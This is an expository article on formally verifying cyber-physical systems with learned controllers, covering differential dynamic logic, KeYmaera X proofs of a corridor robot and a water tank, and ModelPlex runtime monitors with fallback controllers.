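# Formally Verified Control of Physical Systems with Learned Components

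## Cyber-physical systems and differential dynamic logic

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process, which engineers call the plant. Examples include cars with cruise control, trains with automatic braking, surgical robots and aircraft with collision-avoidance computers. The software reads sensors, picks an action and sends it to the motors or brakes, then repeats this a fraction of a second later. The plant keeps moving in the meantime. To formally verify such a system, researchers write a mathematical model of the software and plant together and prove, with a computer checking every step, that no behaviour of the model reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. Since about 2018, researchers have applied this method to machines with a component that learned its behaviour from data. Much of that work uses differential dynamic logic (dL) and its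 theorem prover KeYmaera X, which André Platzer, Stefan Mitsch and their colleagues released in 2015.

A controller's correctness, unlike a sorting program's, depends on its physical surroundings. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes safety as a joint property of the system, its environment and its designers' assumptions about that environment. Its example is a ground robot that must not collide with anything. Correct control code does not keep the robot safe if the brakes have failed or the people around it behave unreasonably, so the safety argument depends as much on the assumption that the brakes work as on any line of the program.

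A proof is always about a model, and it applies to a real machine only as far as the machine behaves like that model. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming a bouncing ball model car.kyx and proving it would not make any actual car safer. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, acknowledge that every model deviates from the real world somewhere, so they check at runtime whether the machine still fits the model.

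The learned components mostly come from reinforcement learning, which produces a controller by trial and error. A learning program, the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many tries it adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state. Many methods also estimate a value function, the total reward to expect from each state onward, and derive a policy that prefers actions leading to high-value states. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a larger one it is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers set by training. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) point out in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that such a controller often returns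 a probability for each action instead of a single choice. It may drive very well and still be hard to verify, because it contains no readable rule about braking near walls. Penalising collisions makes them rarer in training but does not prove that none will happen. The usual approach in work on dL is to prove that every action in a set is safe and let the learned component choose among them.

### Hybrid programs

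A model of a cyber-physical system has to contain two kinds of change. Software changes its variables in jumps; a car's position changes continuously. The second kind calls for differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes (x′ stands for the rate of change of x). A hybrid program is a program that mixes both, and its language is small:

| Program | Name | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
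| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of the expression e |
| `x := *` | arbitrary assignment | x takes some real number, any one at all |
| `?Q` | test | continue if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| `a ∪ b` | choice | run either a or b |
| `a; b` | sequence | run a, then b |
| `a*` | repetition | run a any number of times, including zero |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | continuous motion | x follows the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

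The condition Q in the last line is the domain of the motion. A construct such as "if Q then a, else b" needs no separate entry because it is the choice between `?Q; a` and `?¬Q; b`, and only one of the two tests can succeed.

Bohrer and colleagues use a robot in a corridor as their running example. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's speed, V its maximum speed, and ε the longest time that can pass between two runs of the controller. A stopwatch t measures the time since the last run.

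```
drive  ≡  ?(d ≥ εV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)
stop   ≡  v := 0
ctrl   ≡  (drive ∪ stop); t := 0
plant  ≡  d′ = −v, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε
```

The whole system is `(ctrl; plant)*`. In each cycle, the controller can always stop the robot, but it may drive only if the obstacle is at least εV away, in which case it may pick any speed from 0 to V. It then resets the stopwatch, and the robot moves. During the motion, the distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate v and the stopwatch runs at rate 1. The domain t ≤ ε limits the motion to at most ε, after which the controller runs again. The motion may end sooner, so the model also covers a controller that runs at irregular intervals.

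Those four lines contain two unstated assumptions. The first is that the speed changes instantly, which no real motor can do. Bohrer and colleagues justify this by arguing that their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. The second is that the controller is never late, since the domain t ≤ ε excludes every run in which it is. Modellers have used the same structure, a controller followed by a plant inside a loop, for trains, aircraft and water tanks. It is still standard, and *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies it to a vehicle that follows waypoints under the control of Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving.

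### All runs and some run

Formulas of differential dynamic logic describe what holds after a hybrid program has run. They are evaluated in a state, which assigns a real number to every variable. They include the formulas of real arithmetic, which are built from comparisons such as d ≥ εV using "and", "or", "not", "implies", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers. They also include box and diamond formulas for every hybrid program α. The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true in a state if P is true after at least one such run. A formula is valid if it is true in every state.

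For the robot, the formula to prove is

`d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0`

The formula means that if the robot starts on the near side of the obstacle and the two constants are not negative, then it is still on the near side after every run of the system. A run can end at any instant of the motion and after any number of loop cycles, so every moment of every possible journey is the end of some run. The formula therefore covers every moment of every journey, however long the journey lasts.

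Boxes express safety properties, and diamonds express progress properties, such as the robot being able to get within a centimetre of the wall. Mitsch and Platzer need both for their runtime checks. They use a box to prove that everything the model does is safe and a diamond to check whether the model could have taken a given step of the real machine.

If a program has no runs from some state, every box formula about it is vacuously true there. For example, the corridor robot's safety formula stays valid if we delete the stop branch. When the robot is closer than εV, the driving test fails and the model has no further cycles, so nothing can violate d ≥ 0. A real robot would still have to do something at that point. A useful model therefore needs a second guarantee, that some action is always available. The stop branch provides this in the corridor model because it has no test.

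### Why the controller leaves choices open

Differential dynamic logic can model a controller as a nondeterministic program, which does one of several things without a rule for choosing among them. Platzer gives two reasons for building this nondeterminism into the language. First, it is hard to predict what the car in front will do, and a model that fixed its behaviour would prove nothing about cases where it behaves differently. Second, a model can deliberately leave out details that have little bearing on safety. A car's actual speed may depend on the gear, the speed limit, the fuel mixture and the passengers' comfort, but hardly any of that affects whether it hits a wall. A model that permits "accelerate or brake" is simpler to reason about. A theorem about all its runs also holds for every more specific program whose runs are among them, whereas a proof about one fixed controller does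 not extend to other controllers.

A nondeterministic controller model of this kind, which lists the actions proved safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open, is called a control envelope. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) points out that industrial controllers are often too complex to verify directly, but an envelope need only model the parts that affect safety. One proof then covers many controllers with different aims, such as a train controller that may save fuel and another that may make up for lost time. The advantage is greater still for a learned policy, because checking that an action lies inside the envelope does not require understanding how the policy chose it.

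### The proof for the corridor robot

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof must use induction. This requires a loop invariant, a condition J that is true at the start, remains true after any single cycle that begins with J true, and implies safety. For the corridor robot, J can be the safety condition d ≥ 0 together with V ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0, which hold throughout because no statement changes V or ε. This J is clearly true at the start and clearly implies safety, so it remains to show that if d ≥ 0 before a cycle, then d ≥ 0 after every possible run of `ctrl; plant`.

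The discrete part splits into two branches. After the drive branch, d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V. After the stop branch, d ≥ 0 and v = 0. In both cases t = 0. Only the motion remains, along d′ = −v and t′ = 1 with t ≤ ε.

The standard tool for reasoning about motion is the differential invariant. If a condition is true at the start, and its two sides change at rates that cannot break it anywhere in the domain, then it stays true for as long as the motion lasts. This method cannot prove d ≥ 0 directly, because the left side changes at the rate −v and the right side at the rate 0, and −v ≥ 0 is false for any moving robot. This failure is expected, since d ≥ 0 alone does not ensure that the robot will stop in time.

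A stronger condition does contain it:

`d ≥ v(ε − t)`

The right side is the speed multiplied by the time left before the controller must run again, which is the farthest the robot can still travel under its current decision. The proof checks this condition at three points.

1. At the start of the motion t = 0, so the condition reads d ≥ vε. In the drive branch d ≥ εV, and εV ≥ εv because v ≤ V and ε ≥ 0. In the stop branch v = 0 and the condition reduces to d ≥ 0, which the induction supplies.
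2. During the motion d changes at the rate −v. On the right, v and ε are constant and t grows at the rate 1, so v(ε − t) also changes at the rate −v. The two sides shrink in step, and an inequality that was true at the start remains true.
3. Whenever the motion ends, t ≤ ε and v ≥ 0, so v(ε − t) is at least 0. Hence d ≥ 0.

So J holds again at the end of the cycle, which completes the induction. The middle step of the proof established an auxiliary condition about the motion, then used it as an extra assumption to prove the target condition. This technique is called a differential cut, and most proofs about continuous motion in dL contain at least one.

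The theorem holds for all non-negative values of V and ε. Bohrer and colleagues tried it on a robot with a top speed of V = 25 cm/s and a control cycle of at most ε = 0.22 s, so the driving threshold εV is 5.5 cm. If the robot sets off at full speed exactly 5.5 cm from the wall, it reaches the wall just as the controller must act again, so the bound is tight and leaves no margin for a faulty sensor or a slow brake. Suppose a busy processor then stretches one cycle to 0.4 s. The same controller would let the robot travel 10 cm, far enough to hit the wall. This collision would not contradict the theorem, which assumes that no cycle lasts longer than ε.

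The proof also shows that the envelope is narrower than necessary. Step 1 uses only d ≥ εv, where v is the chosen speed, but the controller requires d ≥ εV, where V is the maximum speed. At four centimetres from the wall, the model forbids all driving, although a robot moving at 10 cm/s would cover only 2.2 cm before its next decision. Testing d ≥ εv instead allows such moves and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. Prebet and colleagues use this more permissive form in their introductory example, a car that chooses its own velocity, and they recommend wide envelopes in general. Width is important for a learned controller because the policy cannot use safe actions that the envelope excludes.

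### How KeYmaera X checks such proofs

KeYmaera X works backwards from the formula to prove. Each step trades a statement about a program for statements about smaller programs, by axioms such as these:

```
[a ∪ b]P     ↔  [a]P ∧ [b]P
[a; b]P      ↔  [a][b]P
[?Q]P        ↔  (Q → P)
[x := e]p(x) ↔  p(e)
```

The first split the robot's proof into a drive branch and a stop branch. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) explains that proof steps continue until every remaining subgoal is an axiom or a valid formula of real arithmetic.

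A prover of this sort is only as trustworthy as the code that applies its axioms, and that code is easy to get wrong. The last axiom, for example, replaces a variable by the value just assigned to it. If a controller sets the speed equal to the current distance, `v := d`, and the robot then moves along d′ = −v, careless substitution turns the motion into d′ = −d, in which the robot slows down as it nears the wall and never touches it. In the actual program, the speed is fixed at the start and the robot reaches the wall after one second. The substitution is wrong because d changes during the motion, and a prover that allowed it would certify a collision as safe. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) discusses an assignment of this kind.

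The first KeYmaera, released in 2007, wrote its proof rules as patterns, with program code to match them against formulas and check their side conditions. It also automatically extended each rule to formulas with further assumptions around them. This is sound for the choice rule but, as Mitsch and Platzer explain, unsound for the loop rule, because what was true at the start need not be true in later cycles. For example, suppose a robot starts 75 cm from the wall and always drives at 25 cm/s, without testing its distance. The induction step succeeds if it may use the assumption d = 75, because the robot covers at most 5.5 cm in one cycle and 69.5 is still greater than 0. The faulty rule could therefore be used to prove that the robot never reaches the wall, although it does so in the fourteenth cycle.

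KeYmaera X avoids most of this code by using uniform substitution. Each axiom is a single concrete formula, which the prover stores word for word. The test axiom, for example, is [?q]p ↔ (q → p). To apply it to the corridor robot, the prover replaces q everywhere by d ≥ εV and p everywhere by the statement about the rest of the program. One general mechanism makes all such replacements and refuses any that would confuse variables as in the example above, so side conditions no longer need separate code for each rule. Platzer puts the core on which soundness depends at under 2,000 lines. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) gives its size as 2.5% of the old KeYmaera's core, but cautions that the two are written in different programming languages. The design has also been easy to extend. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024)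 added a logic for comparing two hybrid programs, and the change to the core took four hours and about 300 lines, most of them new axioms.

Everything else lives outside the core: automatic search, the user interface, the generators that guess invariants, and the proof scripts that users write, known as tactics. An error there can make a proof fail, or waste somebody's afternoon, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because each step still has to pass through the core. (Bohrer and colleagues went further and had a second, independently verified program recheck the finished proofs.)

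Real arithmetic is the exception. The robot's proof ends with claims such as "if ε ≥ 0, v ≤ V and d ≥ εV, then d ≥ εv", which KeYmaera X sends to an outside solver, either Z3 or one of Wolfram's programs, and it accepts the answer. Alfred Tarski showed in the middle of the last century that an algorithm can decide every such question. In the worst case, however, the computation required grows doubly exponentially (as an exponential of an exponential) with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". Realistic models of curved motion or aircraft can produce formulas on which a solver does not finish. Some solvers can return a certificate that the core could check, but according to Platzer this works in practice only for problems of medium complexity, so most large proofs require trusting the solver.

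The corridor robot's equations are easy to solve. The distance at time t is its starting value minus vt, and KeYmaera X could have used that formula. Most equations of interest have no solution that arithmetic can express, and differential invariants are most useful for these because they use only the rates of change. In Platzer's bouncing ball example, a ball with height x and velocity v is dropped from height H under gravity g. The equation 2gx = 2gH − v² (in effect, conservation of energy) holds throughout the fall, since the left side changes at the rate 2gv and the right side at the rate −2v·(−g), which is the same. This check takes one line of algebra and doesn't use the ball's path over time.

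Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan proved in 2018 that dL is complete for such invariants, meaning that it can be used to prove every condition in real arithmetic that a polynomial differential equation preserves and to disprove every one that it doesn't. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) relies on the result being constructive, which means that a procedure can find the proof. The hard part is finding the right invariant, because the rest is in principle mechanical, though it may be slow.

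### What people supply and what machines have taken over

In the classic way of working, a person writes the model, its assumptions and the safety condition, and then supplies the loop invariants, the differential invariants and some help with stubborn arithmetic. For models of the corridor robot's size, Bohrer and colleagues report, the proof is typically automatic once the invariants are there. Results from the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, give an idea of how much help larger problems need. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran KeYmaera X on the same benchmarks without any help and with full proof scripts:

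| Benchmarks | Examples | Proved without help | Proved from scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small models of many shapes | 61 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 85 | 101 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The figure in the second row rose from 59 to 85 in a year. But three of the eight case studies still needed a script, and 40 of the 141 motion problems remained unproved even with scripts.

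The search for the envelope itself has also become partly automatic. Kabra and colleagues built CESAR to fill in the blanks of a model whose author knows the possible actions and the physics but not the conditions under which each action is safe. One of their examples is a train with speed v that must stop before a point e on the track. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller runs at least every T seconds. CESAR first looks for the states from which a perfect controller could keep the train safe for ever. In this case that question has a shortcut: if braking from now on does not save the train, nothing will. The answer is that the remaining distance must exceed v²/2B, the braking distance, and this becomes the loop invariant. An action is then permissible exactly when one cycle of it preserves the invariant. For acceleration the result is that the remaining distance must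 exceed

`vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B`

which is the ground the train covers while accelerating for T seconds plus the braking distance from the higher speed it then has. (The corridor robot's εV is the same calculation with the braking distance set to zero.) CESAR also requires that some action be permissible in every state the invariant allows, which closes the trap of the model without runs. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues extended the idea to games in which the environment plays against the controller, and to goals such as reaching a destination as well as staying safe.

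Language models have since begun to write the proofs. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose a proof script, ran it in KeYmaera X, had the model summarise what went wrong, and repeated the cycle. This method solved all five case studies that the prover's own automation could not, each within eight runs and a budget of 24 dollars. One of them, a coolant system for a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days. When the model was given only the full list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it solved two of the five. KeYmaera X checks every script, so a mistake by the language model can waste time and money but cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

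Their simplest example shows what kind of insight writing the scripts requires. A forest department must keep the populations of a predator and its prey above set minimums. It can only add animals, and any length of time may pass between its chances to do so. The population equations are nonlinear and the time is unbounded, and numerical tools cannot handle this combination. But births and deaths balance at an equilibrium, so if the department tops up both populations to exactly that point, it can safely wait any length of time before adding more. The proof needs a loop invariant (neither population exceeds its equilibrium value), a formula for how many animals to add, and a rarely used rule to show that the equilibrium does not move. GPT-5 found all three and wrote them into a 49-line script. The same system also worked out verified envelopes for four of the five cases when given the models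 without some of their starting assumptions.

When a bound over a limited time is enough, numerical tools can compute a region that should contain every possible trajectory up to a time T. These tools are fast, but they are intricate programs that rely on rounded arithmetic. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) turns their output into dL proofs. The tools describe the motion by a polynomial plus an interval for the error. For x′ = x², starting anywhere between 1 and 1.25 and running for an eighth of a time unit, one such description is z + z²t with an error of at most 1/8 either way, where z is the starting value. The test for a description applies the integral form of the equation to every curve within this error band and checks that the resulting curves stay inside the band. Here the new errors lie between −3/64 and 21/256, strictly inside the band, so a fixed-point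 theorem guarantees that the true solution lies inside it too. Qian and Platzer proved that every description that passes this test with a small margin has a proof in dL. KeYmaera X can check those proofs without any change to its core, and a dedicated checker written in the proof language Lean checks them faster. Qian and Platzer also found errors in two existing tools that could make a wrong region look correct.

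## A water tank: deriving runtime monitors with ModelPlex

The proof for the corridor robot is about a model, and a real robot will differ from it somewhere. Engineers never have an exact description of the real machine, so they cannot prove once and for all that it only does what the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer instead have a computer check, while the machine runs, whether its behavior so far fits the model. Their method, ModelPlex, takes a verified model and produces a formula in plain arithmetic for this check, together with a proof that the formula is correct.

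How much such a check can achieve depends on which part of the safety theorem fails in reality. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, consider each part in turn. Before the machine moves, a program can test the starting assumptions, if sensors can measure them, and keep the machine off if they don't hold. It can also test each of the controller's decisions and override a bad one. The plant is harder to check because there is "No source code for physics", so a program can only observe the motion, compare it with the model and trigger the best available fallback. No runtime check helps if the theorem states the wrong safety condition.

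### The model

Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank that must not overflow as their running example. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level and f the net flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. The controller sets the flow at least once every ε seconds, and t is the time since it last did so.

```
ctrl   ≡  f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0
plant  ≡  x′ = f, t′ = 1  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε
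```

The theorem is `0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)`. Its proof is shorter than the robot's. The controller limits the flow to the remaining room, m − x, divided by the longest possible cycle time, ε, so the level cannot rise above m in one cycle. The safety condition can serve as the loop invariant.

The model is crude. It uses one number for two valves, and the outflow does not depend on the water pressure. Mitsch and Platzer first describe pipes that carry at most one litre per second, but the final upper limit omits that figure, so the model allows an inflow that the pipes could not deliver when the tank is nearly empty. The proof still holds because it also covers the slower flows.

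### Why checking for safety itself comes too late

The simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when x exceeds m, acts too late because the tank has already overflowed. Ordinary software can often stop at such a point and let another part of the program repair the damage, but the tank's controller cannot undo a decision that has already been carried out.

The model stays safe in later cycles because the loop invariant holds, but a monitor that checks the invariant may detect a problem too late. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that any action of the controller will help. For the tank, the invariant is also the same condition as before. An invariant describes only what stays true while the model runs, so it doesn't cover a real tank whose inlet valve has jammed.

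Suppose m = 10, x = 9.9 and ε = 0.2. The level is below the maximum, so both conditions are true. The remaining room is 0.1, and the model allows a flow of at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the controller picks 0.8, the level will be 10.06 at the end of the cycle. Checking the controller's decision catches this error before the valve opens, while a check on the level would detect it only after the overflow.

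### Turning the model into a check

The limit on f is easy to see in a model this small. ModelPlex derives it by proof, along with a matching check on the physics, and the same derivation works for models too large to read.

Let x, f and t be the values at one sample and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ the values at the next. The machine complies with the model if at least one run starts from the earlier values and ends with the later ones, which is a diamond formula:

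`⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

Mitsch and Platzer prove that this formula is true for a pair of states exactly when the model can get from the first to the second. It is a perfect monitor in principle, but evaluating it would mean searching through every choice and every number of cycles, and solving differential equations, within a fraction of a second. The derivation therefore replaces it with a simpler formula that implies it. The simpler formula may be stricter, so it can raise needless alarms, but because it implies the original, it cannot accept a change that the model rules out.

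1. The loop goes first. Whatever a single cycle can explain, the loop can explain too, so ModelPlex drops the star and repeats the check in every cycle.
2. The arbitrary assignment `f := *` becomes "there exists an f", and the test becomes a condition on that f:
   `∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨t := 0; plant⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺))`
3. The differential equation has a simple solution. After a time T the level is x + fT and the stopwatch shows T. The remaining diamond therefore means that some duration T explains the new values, with the domain true all the way:
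   `∃T ≥ 0 (∀s (0 ≤ s ≤ T → x + fs ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x⁺ = x + fT ∧ f⁺ = f ∧ t⁺ = T)`
4. The equations at the end reveal which f and T to use, namely f⁺ and t⁺. Substituting them removes both occurrences of "there exists".
5. The "for all" covers every moment of the cycle. Since the level changes along a straight line, it is never negative if it is not negative at either end. An arithmetic solver finds this simplification.

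What remains is

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0
∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

An ordinary proof attempt would fail here, because the remaining formula is false for most values of its variables and so cannot be proved in advance. ModelPlex uses this formula as the monitor. In each cycle, the computer substitutes the measured values into the formula, and if the result is true, the proof is complete for that step of that run.

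With the numbers from above, the first line accepts a flow of 0.5 and rejects 0.8. If the controller chooses 0.5, a sample after 0.15 seconds must show a level of 9.975. If it shows 9.99, the level has risen faster than a flow of 0.5 allows, and the second line fails although the tank is not yet full. A sample that arrives after 0.3 seconds violates the last line, so the check also catches a late controller cycle, which the safety theorem assumes does not happen.

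Deriving the monitor with a prover guards against mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, someone might translate the assignment `t := 0` into the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because t keeps increasing after the assignment. They might also check x ≥ 0 only at the end of the motion and forget to check it at the beginning.

All the computationally intensive arithmetic happens before the machine starts. Evaluating the finished formula for given numbers then takes only time proportional to its length. Rounding could still make a false comparison evaluate to true. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and accepts a comparison only if it holds in the worst case. VeriPhy later compiled monitors of this kind to verified machine code.

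### Controller, model and prediction monitors

The formula combines a condition on the controller's decision with one on the motion, and a computer should check these at different times. ModelPlex derives three monitors from one model.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it compares | Formula before simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | after the decision, before the actuators receive it | the decision with the control envelope | `⟨ctrl⟩(new values ∧ Q)` |
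| Model | at the start of each cycle | the last two samples with control and physics together | `⟨ctrl; plant⟩(new values)` |
| Prediction | after the decision, before the actuators receive it | everything that could happen in the next cycle with the loop invariant J | `⟨ctrl⟩(new values ∧ Q ∧ [disturbed plant] J)` |

Here "new values" abbreviates the equations x = x⁺ and so on, and Q is the domain of the motion.

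For the controller monitor, ModelPlex removes the differential equation, which is allowed because a motion can last for zero time if Q is true at the start. In the tank, this leaves the limits on f⁺ and the condition x ≥ 0. The theorem behind this monitor assumes that the safety proof used J, that J is true now, and that only the variables the controller sets have changed. Under these assumptions, if a decision passes the monitor, the verified model could have made it, J is still true, and the plant model can continue from there.

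The theorem does not depend on how the controller reached its decision, so Prebet and colleagues can apply the technique to black-box controllers. For their introductory car, the monitor is `p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0`. It checks that the decision leaves the position p unchanged, that the new velocity v⁺ keeps the position above zero for a full cycle of length T, and that the clock t resets to zero.

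The theorem for the model monitor is stronger but needs more assumptions. The model must be proved safe, the run must begin in a state that satisfies the initial conditions, and constants such as m and ε must not change. Quantities that the model never mentions, such as the water temperature, may change. If every pair of consecutive samples has passed the monitor, the current state is safe and J is true in it. The proof is a simple induction, because consecutive steps that the model allows form a run that the model allows. The theorem also establishes that J is true in the current state, which the controller monitor assumes.

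Both of these monitors assume that the coming motion will follow the model. The prediction monitor relaxes this assumption by replacing x′ = f with a motion whose rate may lie anywhere between f − δ and f + δ, and it requires J to hold after every such motion of up to ε seconds. For the tank, this lowers the upper limit on the flow to (m − x)/ε − δ. With δ = 0.05, the highest permissible flow at x = 9.9 is 0.45. A flow of 0.5, which the controller monitor accepts, could lift the level to 10.01. The theorem guarantees that J holds throughout the next cycle if the real deviation never exceeds δ and the next check comes within ε seconds. The safety proof can still use the ideal equations, because the disturbance matters only for a single cycle at a time.

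When a monitor's check fails, a fallback controller takes over. This follows the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a simple, reliable controller can replace an experimental one. Simplex systems switch when the experimental controller misses a deadline or violates its specification, but they do not check the plant's behaviour. ModelPlex adds that check and derives the switching condition by proof.

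The fallback's guarantee depends on whether a monitor rejected a decision or a motion. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove a theorem for each case in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. A rejected decision has not yet reached the valves, so the fallback controller can replace it, and J then holds at the next sample if the water behaves as modelled. When a motion is rejected, it has already happened, and the theorem guarantees only that the fallback would have preserved J had it acted at the last good sample, before the deviation began. Only the margin that a prediction monitor kept in advance covers the time from that sample until the fallback acts. Even with that margin, the fallback needs working hardware, and it cannot drain the tank if the deviation is due to a jammed outlet.

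### Noise, unseen motion and the bound on deviation

No level sensor's readings will satisfy the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor derived from an ideal model would repeatedly hand control to the fallback. It would also flag harmless events. If the controller opens the outlet of an empty tank, the level stays at zero, but the equation gives a negative level.

Mitsch and Platzer respond by writing the expected errors into the model and deriving the monitor afresh. In their extended tank, the measured level x_s may differ from the true one by up to u, the real inflow may be d times the commanded flow, and the clock may lose a fraction c of the time. The limit on the flow becomes

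`(m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε)`

With a sensor error of 0.02, a flow up to 10% too strong and a clock up to 5% slow, the highest allowed flow at a measured level of 9.9 falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. The new model monitor accepts a pair of samples if some constant disturbance within the bounds could have produced them. Fluctuating disturbances need no separate check, because a fluctuating flow has the same total effect as its average. Only deviations beyond the expected ones now trigger the fallback, but the controller has to stay within a narrower envelope.

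Tolerating more noise does not help the monitors detect motion between samples. Within one cycle the level could climb from 9.9 to 10.1 and sink back to 10.0. The two samples would fit a flow of 0.5 perfectly, even though the tank had overflowed. Sampling more often makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Mitsch and Platzer cite an earlier result that evaluating a motion at separate points cannot determine which states it reaches unless its rate of change has a known limit. That limit is the δ of the prediction monitor. Engineers have to establish it from tests and data sheets because no theorem supplies it, and if their figure is too small, the guarantee fails without any alarm. Without a bound, the monitors still detect every deviation visible at the samples, but the fallback is only a best effort.

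Like ModelPlex, *MoULDyS* (2024) uses a model of the system at runtime, but it assumes that the model includes everything the real system can do. ModelPlex checks this assumption, at least at the sampled moments.

### A simulated tank and the size of the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with m = 1 and a control cycle of two seconds. They deliberately used a flawed controller that kept the same inflow for its first three cycles. At the third decision, after four seconds, this inflow was too high for the remaining room, so the controller monitor rejected it and the fallback drained some water. Normal operation then continued until the twelfth second, when the simulation added an unannounced inflow of 1/20. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's commands were valid. The model monitor detected it at the next sample, two seconds later, and the fallback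 took over. The extra water had raised the level by only 0.1, so the tank was still safe. A larger unannounced inflow could have filled the tank before that sample, and this run did not include a prediction monitor. This single simulated run demonstrates the mechanism but provides no data on how often real tanks would set off the alarms.

For larger systems, monitors are practical only if their formulas stay small enough to evaluate in every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for earlier case studies, first in the old KeYmaera and then in KeYmaera X. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and the times are for the controller monitors in KeYmaera X.

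| Case | Controller monitor, KeYmaera | Controller monitor, KeYmaera X | Time to derive | Model monitor, KeYmaera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 0.3 s | 32 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 3.3 s | 1,111 |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 23.4 s | – |
| Speed limits on a motorway | 2,452 | 163 | 2.1 s | 19,850 |
| European train control | 153 | – | – | – |

A small processor can evaluate a formula with 163 operators in far less than one control cycle. The older tool split the proof into many branches, each of which repeated nearly the same conditions. It used Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, to merge them, and then had to verify the merged formula again. For cruise control and the robot, this last step took more than 1,000 seconds. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place on a single branch, so it produces the monitor and its proof together. At the time, it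 could not handle differential inequalities or arbitrary differential equations inside a diamond, and the only model monitor it produced was the tank's, with 58 operators. Model monitors matter most for detecting physical deviations, but there was the least evidence that they scale.

### When the true state is out of sight

A subtler problem remains when the model includes a tolerance, because the loop invariant is about the true water level and the computer has only readings. The monitor in Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper accepts two consecutive readings if the model can get from a possible true level near the first to one near the second.

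At runtime, the monitor has to find only one possible true value, within the sensor's tolerance Δ of the reading, that fits. The actual value may be different, so the designers must prove before the machine runs that the controller preserves J for all true values within Δ of the reading. A passed check then guarantees that J is true of the actual state. The theorem assumes that the sensor is never off by more than Δ.

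Checking only pairs of readings allows slow drift. After n accepted steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). In Mitsch and Platzer's example, one aircraft measures another's constant speed. With Δ = 0.1, the discrepancy can reach 2.2 after ten steps, although the speed itself is only 0.5. They fix this by carrying forward an interval that contains every true value consistent with all readings so far.

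Suppose the readings are 0.55, 0.68 and 0.80. Each differs from the one before by less than 2Δ = 0.2, so the pairwise monitor accepts them all. The first reading places the true speed between 0.45 and 0.65, and the second places it between 0.58 and 0.78. Together they leave 0.58 to 0.65, but the third places it at 0.70 or above. No constant speed fits all three, so the monitor with memory raises an alarm. This monitor stores only the two ends of the interval, however long the flight lasts.

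The same paper removes the need to solve the differential equation, which step 3 of the tank's derivation relied on. When an aircraft turns, the solution for its path can't be expressed in arithmetic. But the safety proof uses only differential invariants, not the exact path. Mitsch and Platzer therefore replace the plant with a program that may jump to any state satisfying those invariants, and derive the monitor from that program. For the two aircraft, the monitor compares a single quantity, computed from their relative position and heading, before and after the motion. It correctly accepts any deviation that leaves this quantity unchanged, because the safety proof covers that deviation too.

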